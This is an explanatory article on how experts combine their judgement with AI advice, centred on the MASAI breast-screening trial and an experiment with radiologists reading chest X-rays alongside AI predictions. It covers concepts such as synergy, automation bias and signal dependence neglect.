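# How experts judge with AI: measured gains, typical errors and the limits of scaling

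## What joint human–AI judgement is and how it is measured

In joint human–AI judgement, a person and an AI system both contribute to a single judgement, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a verdict on a scientific claim. People and machines often err on different cases, so each could in principle catch mistakes that the other misses. How often they do so depends on how an organisation arranges the work, and the measured benefit depends on what researchers compare the joint result with.

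### Two ways to share the work

In assisted judgement, a person sees the AI's output and then makes the final decision. For example, software marks a possible pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) on a chest scan, and a radiologist examines the spot and decides whether there is a clot. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists as they began to use software for this task between 2019 and 2022. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative readings but only 84% of its positive ones.

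Division of labour assigns whole cases or steps either to a person or to an AI, so that neither has to weigh the other's opinion on the same case. Software might, for instance, report normal chest X-rays by itself and send the rest to a radiologist. British hospitals cannot yet do this because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*).

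The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar favour separate roles for AI and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). The AI might prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, draft the report afterwards, or handle some cases alone. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists who review images with AI assistance sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount its valid findings. Separating the roles avoids this problem, but then nobody looks again at an X-ray that the software has wrongly cleared. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared images. They also worry that radiologists who see only abnormal images will become worse at recognising normal ones. That would be a form of deskilling,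 the loss of unaided ability after working regularly with AI, which is also a risk of assisted judgement.

### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many authors call complementarity, means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone on the same task.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 106 experiments, describes one experiment in which people and AI achieved synergy on one task but not on another. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%, so the pair did better than either alone. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%, so the pair did better than people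 alone but worse than the AI.

Synergy compares the joint score with the better of the human-alone and AI-alone scores, so it cannot be calculated without both. If the researchers had not scored the AI alone on the hotel reviews, they would have seen people improve from 55% to 69% and reported a success, without knowing that the AI alone scored four points higher. Most studies omit the AI-alone score. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated successor to the earlier review, only 171 of 1,955 measured effects came with one.

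Augmentation can still be the right target where law or ethics forbids an AI to decide alone. Synergy does not guarantee good performance. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can achieve it just by performing less badly together than either does alone.

### Four things a person can do with advice

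When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The person can follow the advice or override it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the AI | correct reliance | over-reliance |
| Person overrides the AI | under-reliance | correct override |

Over-reliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong. Automation bias is the habit of accepting automated advice without enough checking. Under-reliance, or automation neglect, is rejecting or underweighting the AI's advice when it is right.

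To count these outcomes, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. If a radiologist and the software both report a clot, the radiologist may have followed the software, or both may have seen the same thing. The 97% agreement on negative embolism readings therefore does not by itself show how far anyone relied on the software. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found that in 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed, people answered first, then saw the advice, then answered again. From the two answers, researchers can calculate the outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines, which are how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when the reverse is true. Some experiments also count people as over-relying when they were already wrong and a wrong AI confirmed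 their answer, so published over-reliance rates are not always comparable.

### One hundred cases

Imagine that a doctor and an AI each judge the same 100 cases separately.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The doctor alone scores 80 and the AI alone 85. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 95, missing only the five cases that both get wrong.

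Suppose the doctor now sees the AI's answers, makes the final decisions, and keeps every answer on which the two agree. Seventy cases are then certain to be right and five certain to be wrong, so the pair's score depends on the 25 disagreements. If the doctor decides *k* of these correctly, the pair scores 70 + *k*. The AI alone scores 85, so the pair beats it only if *k* is greater than 15, which means the doctor must decide more than 60% of the disagreements correctly.

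Beating the unaided doctor is much easier, because *k* need only exceed 10. A doctor who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would get 12.5 of them right on average and score 82.5. So augmentation can appear even when people have no skill at telling good advice from bad, just because the AI is more accurate than they are.

The same condition can be stated by counting overrides. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that if agreed answers stand and the AI is more accurate than the human, synergy occurs exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones. Each right override gives the pair one more correct answer than the AI alone, and each wrong one gives it one fewer. The paper also checks the rule on existing clinical data. In one study, radiologists judged knee scans with a simulated AI and kept their own answer against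 the AI's 440 times. They were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, and their final accuracy was 77%, between the 76% they reached alone and the AI's 80%.

Cases in which a person is right to override the AI are known as "broken leg" cases, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg would predict otherwise. Such cases become rarer as the AI improves. If the AI alone were right in 20 of the 25 disagreements instead of 15, the doctor would have to choose correctly in more than 80% of them to do better than the AI alone.

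People in experiments tend to fall short of the threshold because they hold on to their first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person wrong, and people then took its advice only 34% of the time. In the 13% of cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. People therefore ended up with the right answer in about 52% of these disagreements, but they needed about 62% to match the AI. At these rates, the pair would score 83 on the 100 cases above, better than the doctor but worse than the AI.

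Berger and colleagues also tested a method in which nobody weighs advice. The person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who has seen neither answer breaks any tie. This beat advice-giving in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. On the pooled rates, the second person was right in about 62% of disagreements, roughly the same rate as always accepting the AI's answer would give.

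The rule has an exception, since people sometimes revise an answer on which they and the AI agreed. Orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures did this in another of Campagner and colleagues' datasets. They corrected ten shared errors but changed sixteen correct answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy still reached 88%, compared with 79% alone and 78% for the AI, because they resolved their disagreements with the AI so well.

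### Errors that coincide

In the 100 cases, the doctor can improve on the AI's score because the two mostly make mistakes on different cases. If they still scored 80 and 85 but all 15 of the AI's errors fell among the doctor's 20, the doctor would never be right when the AI was wrong. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would then score 85, the same as the AI alone, so synergy would be impossible. Judges who tend to be wrong on the same cases have correlated errors, measured by an ordinary correlation that is 1 when the mistakes coincide exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. In the original table it is about 0.14.

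Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that, under a standard statistical model of confidence, no rule for combining two answers and their confidence levels can beat the better judge above a certain correlation. The proof does not cover discussions in which the pair reaches an answer that neither started with.

Measured correlations are often well above 0.14. On a set of AI-safety questions, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between people and an AI model, against 0.60 between two AI models, so a person contributed more independent judgement than a second model did. Groups of people scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%. Always choosing the better of their answers would have scored about 77% to 78%, but the methods tested for choosing between them did little better than the AI alone. Mistakes may be easier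 to exploit when they follow a pattern. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that errors in some datasets clustered by type, which suggested sending technical threats to the AI and attempts at social manipulation to people.

### Scoring a judgement

A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of mistake a judge makes. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases the judge flags, and specificity is the share of normal cases the judge clears. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) tabulates both for software that sorts chest X-rays. In a Danish study, the software flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal images, a sensitivity of 99.1%, but cleared only 120 of 429 normal ones, a specificity of 28.0%. Raising one measure usually lowers the other, because software tuned to miss almost no abnormal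 images also flags many normal ones.

Performance is also harder to judge when abnormal cases are rare. Among 1.3 million X-rays from visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, 1.5% were abnormal, so a reader who called every image normal would have been right 98.5% of the time while missing every abnormal one. The software had a sensitivity of 96.2% and a specificity of 72.5%, and about 95% of the images it flagged were normal.

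Many judgements are stated as probabilities. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgements are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a place where it rains on one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

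The Brier score rewards forecasters for distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, as well as for calibration. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters are people identified by their unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments scored with measures of this kind.

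### Test cases, live practice and the wait for an answer

Much of the evidence comes from written test cases. A researcher describes a patient whose diagnosis is known and asks many doctors for their view, some with AI and some without. This allows a clean comparison without putting anyone at risk, but the case writer has already picked out the facts that matter. In live practice, doctors must find those facts by asking and examining, often in a hurry, and most patients may have nothing seriously wrong.

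The mix of patients can greatly change a result. In one British hospital sample reviewed by Vasilev and colleagues, 85% of the X-rays were abnormal and the software cleared 15.0% of the images. In an Indian set of a million images, nearly all of them normal, it cleared 99.8%. Only three of the 11 studies in the review used a realistic mix of patients. Experiments on reliance have a similar weakness. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices and seven used a simulated AI.

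All of these measures depend on eventually learning the right answer. Ferrario and colleagues stress that synergy can be observed only afterwards, not when a person is making the decision. The cases that follow therefore run roughly from judgements that people can soon check to ones they may never check. Breast screening comes first, because biopsies and follow-up show whether a woman had cancer. Forecasts of world events take months or years to resolve.

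Estimates of the risk of global catastrophe are the hardest to check, and even a long wait may not show which are accurate. If the true yearly chance of a disaster is one in a thousand, a forecaster who says one in a hundred overstates it tenfold, but their Brier score will on average be only 0.00008 worse than that of a forecaster who gives the exact chance.

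## Breast cancer screening in Sweden: AI in place of most second readings

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, because the second reader finds some cancers the first misses. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a pooled estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading also doubles the reading work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

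Kristina Lång, a breast radiologist at Lund University, leads the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). It tested whether software could pick out the few mammograms that need a second reader and leave the rest to a single reader. MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, and its main result appeared in The Lancet in January 2026.

### How the trial worked

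Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. After a radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each of the other 105,934 women to one of two groups. The women and the radiographers did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did. All sixteen radiologists worked at one unit in Malmö, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

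In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, and the second could see the first one's opinion. They could clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara analysed the images first and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the marks. The program labelled the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists were supposed to recall all of these women except obvious false alarms. The program failed on the images of 342 women, so two radiologists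 read those as usual.

The scores separated the women sharply. Lång and colleagues broke down the first 80,000 participants, about half of whom were in the AI group.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found at screening | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The table slightly overstates the software's performance. A radiologist who knows that an image has a low score may examine it less carefully, and the table omits cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed. Such a cancer would turn up later as an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Interval cancers generally have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening, so the trial used their number as its main measure.

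### The results in counts

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up in the Lancet (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*).

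| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The investigators did not time the readings, but at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the saving would be about 970 hours.

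With this smaller workload, the radiologists found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 9% to 51%, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. They recalled 83 more women, so they raised only seven more false alarms. The gain had been 20% among the first 80,000 women, so it must have been well above 29% among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software and coming to trust it.

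### What non-inferiority means, and the "12% reduction"

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the investigators fix in advance, rather than whether it is better. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, such as saving work. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. If double reading leaves 93 interval cancers in a group of this size, a true number of up to about 112 with AI-supported reading would still count as acceptable.

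The AI-supported method would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates lay below 1.20. Gommers and colleagues found a ratio of 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed narrowly. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The widely reported "12% reduction" comes from the ratio of 0.88. It correctly describes the counts of interval cancers, 82 against 93, but the trial did not establish that AI-supported reading lowers the interval cancer rate. Superiority was a secondary hypothesis, and confirming it required the upper end of the ratio's confidence interval to fall below 1. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In a group of 53,000, that range is from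 37 fewer interval cancers to 15 more.

Much of the coverage obscured the fact that the fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer" interval cancers without giving a confidence interval. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval*, described the decreases as significant, which is statistically incorrect. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, from an expert panel, correctly calls the fall non-significant.

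MASAI was too small to show whether AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. If it does cut them from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a trial would need roughly 570,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming it. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, against 59 in the control group, and 38 larger than two centimetres, against 48. These differences all favour AI-supported reading, which is encouraging, but chance could produce even the gap between 43 and 59.

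### The 65 extra cancers

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers diagnosed later, that were found at screening. It was 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group.

The women were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet two years later, doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Part of the difference may be due to chance, and part is probably cancers that women in the control group also have and that later screenings will find. The rest would be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman but lead to needless treatment. Sensitivity counts overdiagnosed cancers as successes, so an increase in sensitivity does not rule out overdiagnosis.

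The worry about overdiagnosis goes back to the first results, in which screening found 60 in situ cancers (ones that have not spread into surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without. Some in situ cancers, mainly low-grade ones, never progress. One expert, whose reaction the Science Media Centre collected in 2023, asked to see the cancers by grade and biological subtype, since similar patterns in both groups would lessen the worry.

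Hernström and colleagues supplied that breakdown two years later. For the most common type of in situ cancer, each group had three low-grade cases, but the AI group had 12 more high-grade cases and 9 more intermediate-grade cases. The researchers conclude that the software mostly helped radiologists find clinically important cancers. They also cite the extra invasive cancers, which were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive subtype, compared with 6 in the other group.

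This is a good answer for in situ cancer but a weaker one for invasive cancer, because 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The number of tumours larger than two centimetres was also about the same in both groups, at 44 and 48. If AI-supported reading finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer large tumours should appear in later screening rounds, but MASAI covered only one round.

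### Where the gain came from

In MASAI, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. The results cannot be used to calculate synergy, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone and the investigators never ran the software on the control group's images.

The radiologists clearly added something. Among the first 80,000 women, the software gave its top score to 2,875 examinations. Recalling all of those women would have produced a recall rate of 7.2%. The radiologists recalled 416 of them, and half of these had cancer. They also recalled fewer than 40% of the women whom the software had labelled extra high risk, despite their instructions. However, a stricter cut-off would have lowered the software's own recall rate, and it is unknown how many cancers it would then have found.

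The closest comparison with AI alone uses British screening data and a different product. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 mammograms. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% against the radiologist's 43.7%, and a specificity of 94.3% against 95.2%. AI alone may therefore find more cancers than a single reader, but with more false alarms. Both sensitivities are far below the Swedish ones, partly because researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted more later cancers as missed.

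Sorting the cases explains the saved work. It is less likely to explain the extra cancers found, since it removed the second reader for more than nine in ten women and added a reader for none. Radiologists more plausibly found these cancers because they saw the AI's scores or marks, or because of a change in how carefully they read. Lång and colleagues showed the scores deliberately. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew that cancer was rare among the images they were reading, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew that it was common.

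Earlier studies provide only limited evidence about why detection rose in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists read every examination with AI support, without using AI to sort them. On ordinary mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, similar to the MASAI gain at the same ages. However, the comparison group was historical, and recalls also rose. Two other studies, in Sweden and Hungary, added AI to a single radiologist's reading and found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. In the Swedish study, radiologists saw the AI's information only at the consensus meeting. Hernström and colleagues think MASAI's larger gain may be due to radiologists seeing this information during the first reading, or to the software.

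Showing scores can also encourage radiologists to rely too much on the AI. Lång and colleagues take the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that automation bias did no harm, but that rate would reveal only excessive trust in high scores. Too much trust in low scores would show up among the interval cancers, which did not increase by more than the trial's margin. The investigators warn that over-reliance could still grow if radiologists come to regard the software as proven.

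### One country, one product, one round

The radiologists whom Hall interviewed accepted the results but questioned how widely they apply. Amy Patel of the University of Kansas pointed out that American mammograms usually get one reader, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. Stamatia Destounis, who runs a breast clinic in Rochester, New York, noted that nobody yet knows whether the benefits last into later rounds of screening. The trial also used one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

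The investigators concede most of these points, but reply that they excluded no eligible woman, that almost nobody opted out, and that differences between radiologists probably matter more than differences between machines or programs. They did not record race or ethnicity, but up to 35% of the population they drew on has an immigrant background. They are also storing the trial's mammograms to test newer software against the known outcomes.

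The reply about software is the least convincing, because the software's performance can vary between programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, pooled studies of AI reading alone and found an average accuracy of 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a new programme, the figure could plausibly be between 0.73 and 0.96. The distribution of scores can also vary between places. Transpara was meant to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but among the first 80,000 MASAI participants, 21% scored 1 and 7.2% scored 10. When the British researchers installed Google's system at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold.

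Newer software may not reduce missed cancers much either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one. The share of screen-detected cancers that got the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but for interval cancers it stayed at about 45%, partly because many interval cancers are invisible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier three-dimensional mammograms of 46 interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 19. The AI had marked the right spot in 16 and a wrong one in 11.

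It is also unclear whether AI screening would pay for itself. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* mentions Norwegian modelling in which AI pays for itself if it prevents even a small share of missed cancers, and notes that the drop in Sweden was larger than the share required. But that comparison relies on a 12% drop that the trial did not establish. The investigators' own economic analysis was still under way.

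### Screening studies since

Other programmes have found more cancers with AI, but they did not randomise women. A nationwide German study led by Nora Eisemann of the University of Lübeck reported a higher cancer detection rate without significantly more recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-supported mammography is safe and effective in real-world settings*.

A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further than MASAI and fully divided the work between software and radiologists. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes how the software cleared low-risk images with no radiologist reading them. The MASAI figures suggest why this is tempting. If nobody had read the images that scored 1 to 7, radiologists would have had three-quarters fewer examinations to read and would have missed six of 244 cancers.

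Workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, according to the abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces. But recalls rose by 14.8%, failing the study's non-inferiority test. On three-dimensional mammography, detection and recalls stayed about the same. Handing over the easy cases therefore saved more work than MASAI did, but on ordinary mammograms it brought extra recalls, which the Swedish radiologists had largely avoided.

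A larger British trial, EDITH, will test some of the questions MASAI left open. It has begun recruiting and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes three groups. One gets the usual two readers. In another, AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers the first one missed. In the third, AI sorts the images beforehand, much as in MASAI. Each centre will be randomly assigned one of several approved AI products, and a side study will compare the products' accuracy on the same mammograms.

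EDITH's investigators will count a method as better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and as acceptable on recalls if it adds no more than two recalls per 1,000. They will first report cancers found and women recalled, then the interval cancers, which they will count over three years.

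## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines how radiologists use an AI's score once they see it, which the Swedish trial could not show. The researchers gave chest X-rays to 227 professional radiologists and varied what other information they could see. They first circulated the study in 2023 and revised it in August 2026.

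Most of the radiologists were hired through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were recruited from a hospital group in Vietnam. The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to give a probability for each finding on a list.

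Radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can change how they read an image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. The experiment therefore varied access to both the clinical history and the AI predictions.

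| | No AI prediction | AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| Clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of the AI's predictions, and comparing the rows gives the effect of the history. Before starting, the radiologists studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, learned that the AI was given only the image, and had to pass a short quiz.

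Radiologists differ a lot in skill and their time is expensive, so every participant worked under all four conditions. One group of 159 read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition. The 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. A further 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. They could not have remembered an AI prediction during the unaided reading, but this design cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look. The average effects were similar in all three groups.

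For each finding, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the structures around it.

### Five specialists as the standard of truth

Many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, to estimate the probability of each finding in all 324 patients from the X-ray and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of the five estimates was above 50%.

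A radiologist's error is the absolute difference between their stated probability that a condition is present and the panel's verdict, counted as 1 for present and 0 for absent. A radiologist who says 30% when the panel says present has an error of 0.70. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of specialists, who could be wrong.

### What the AI and the history added

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a reader assigns a higher probability of a finding to an X-ray that has it than to one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85. Ideally combining a radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's prediction would have scored 0.88, so the predictions could have made the radiologists more accurate.

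| | Average error against the panel | Average gap from the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 0.212 |
| Change when the AI's prediction is added | +0.003 | −0.040 |
| Change when the history is added | −0.009 | −0.001 |

The radiologists' probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions but no closer to the panel's verdicts. The margin of error around the AI's effect runs from roughly −0.005 to +0.011, which rules out a reduction of more than about 2% in the starting error. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions. Clinical history reduced the error by a small but statistically significant 4%.

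The finding that AI predictions did not help on average is more robust than the finding that patient histories helped. The panel that set the standard of truth had seen the histories, so radiologists who also saw them were more likely to agree with it. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other standards of truth. When they replaced the panel with the pooled opinion of the other participants who had seen only the X-ray, the benefit of history disappeared. The benefit also shrank and was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which the panel was clear. Across all these versions, the AI's effect on error ranged from a reduction of 0.006 to an increase of 0.019.

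The AI's rank depends even more on the standard used to measure accuracy. Judged against the pooled opinion of the other participants, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of radiologists. That standard probably favours people who share the participants' habits, just as the Mount Sinai panel may favour people who read X-rays like its members. Without confirmed diagnoses, nobody can tell which ranking is more accurate.

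Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data by scoring each answer as right or wrong across 15 findings. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Both percentages are high largely because most of the findings are rare. Across 13 of the 15, the panel judged the finding present only 4.3% of the time.

### When the predictions helped and when they hurt

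The near-zero average combines effects in opposite directions. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction lowered their own estimates and their errors fell. When it gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their errors rose. Too few patients had predictions above 80% to measure the effect in that range.

Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists who had been unsure when they read the X-ray unaided, and it hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Some of this pattern would probably appear without any AI, because a radiologist's probabilities vary from one reading of an X-ray to the next, and an unusually confident reading tends to be followed by a less confident one. Grouping the results by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because the AI always gives the same number for a given X-ray.

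A person who used information perfectly would never do worse on average with more of it, since they could always ignore it. Middling AI predictions made radiologists do worse, so the radiologists were combining the predictions with their own readings wrongly.

### How radiologists combined the two readings

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 25% is 1 to 3, or 0.33. New evidence multiplies the odds by how many times likelier that evidence is if the finding is present than if it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the ideal reasoner adds the logarithm of this ratio to the log-odds from their own reading. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%,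 and negative log-odds to lower probabilities.

Real people may give the two parts the wrong weights, so the model attaches a weight to each:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *d* × log-odds from own reading + *b* × evidence from the AI

In this model, the ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means *b* is larger than *d*.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 25%, which is −1.10 in log-odds. The AI's prediction reflects something the radiologist overlooked and is six times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. The logarithm of 6 is 1.79, so the ideal answer is −1.10 + 1.79 = 0.69, or 67%. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 adds only 0.26 × 1.79 = 0.47, which gives −0.63, or 35%, and still thinks the finding is probably absent.

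Underweighting the AI's advice loses some of its benefit but cannot by itself make anyone's decisions worse. The radiologist moves in the right direction but stops too soon, so any decision that changes is one the ideal reasoner would also have changed. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for *d* = 1. The harm done by the AI's middling predictions must therefore have another cause.

Agarwal and colleagues' explanation is that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both readings come from the same image. They call this double counting signal dependence neglect. Suppose that about 15% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance that the finding is present. The AI, responding to the same shadow, also gives 40%. Its prediction adds no new information, so the estimate should stay at 40%. But a radiologist who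 treats the prediction as separate evidence will raise the estimate, because 40% is well above the usual 15%. Going from 15% to 40% is a rise of 1.33 in log-odds. Adding that to the log-odds of the radiologist's own 40%, which is −0.41, gives 0.92, or 72%. The radiologist now thinks the finding is probably present, although both original estimates were below 50%.

To measure the weights, the researchers needed to know how much the AI's prediction added to what each radiologist had already seen. They used the 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the AI. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from each radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions, and treated its output as the ideal combination. They then compared three versions of the updating formula with the probabilities that radiologists reported after seeing the AI.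 The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own fitted far better than the two in which they allow for it, with a misfit score of 3 against 29 and 32.

In the best-fitting version, *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and gave nearly full weight to their own reading. In the shared-shadow example, these weights give 0.88 × −0.41 + 0.26 × 1.33 ≈ 0, so the radiologist ends up at about 50% instead of 40%. Underweighting the AI reduces the harm from double counting but does not remove it. Most patients with middling AI predictions do not have the finding, so an unjustified rise from 40% to 50% usually moves the radiologist further from the truth.

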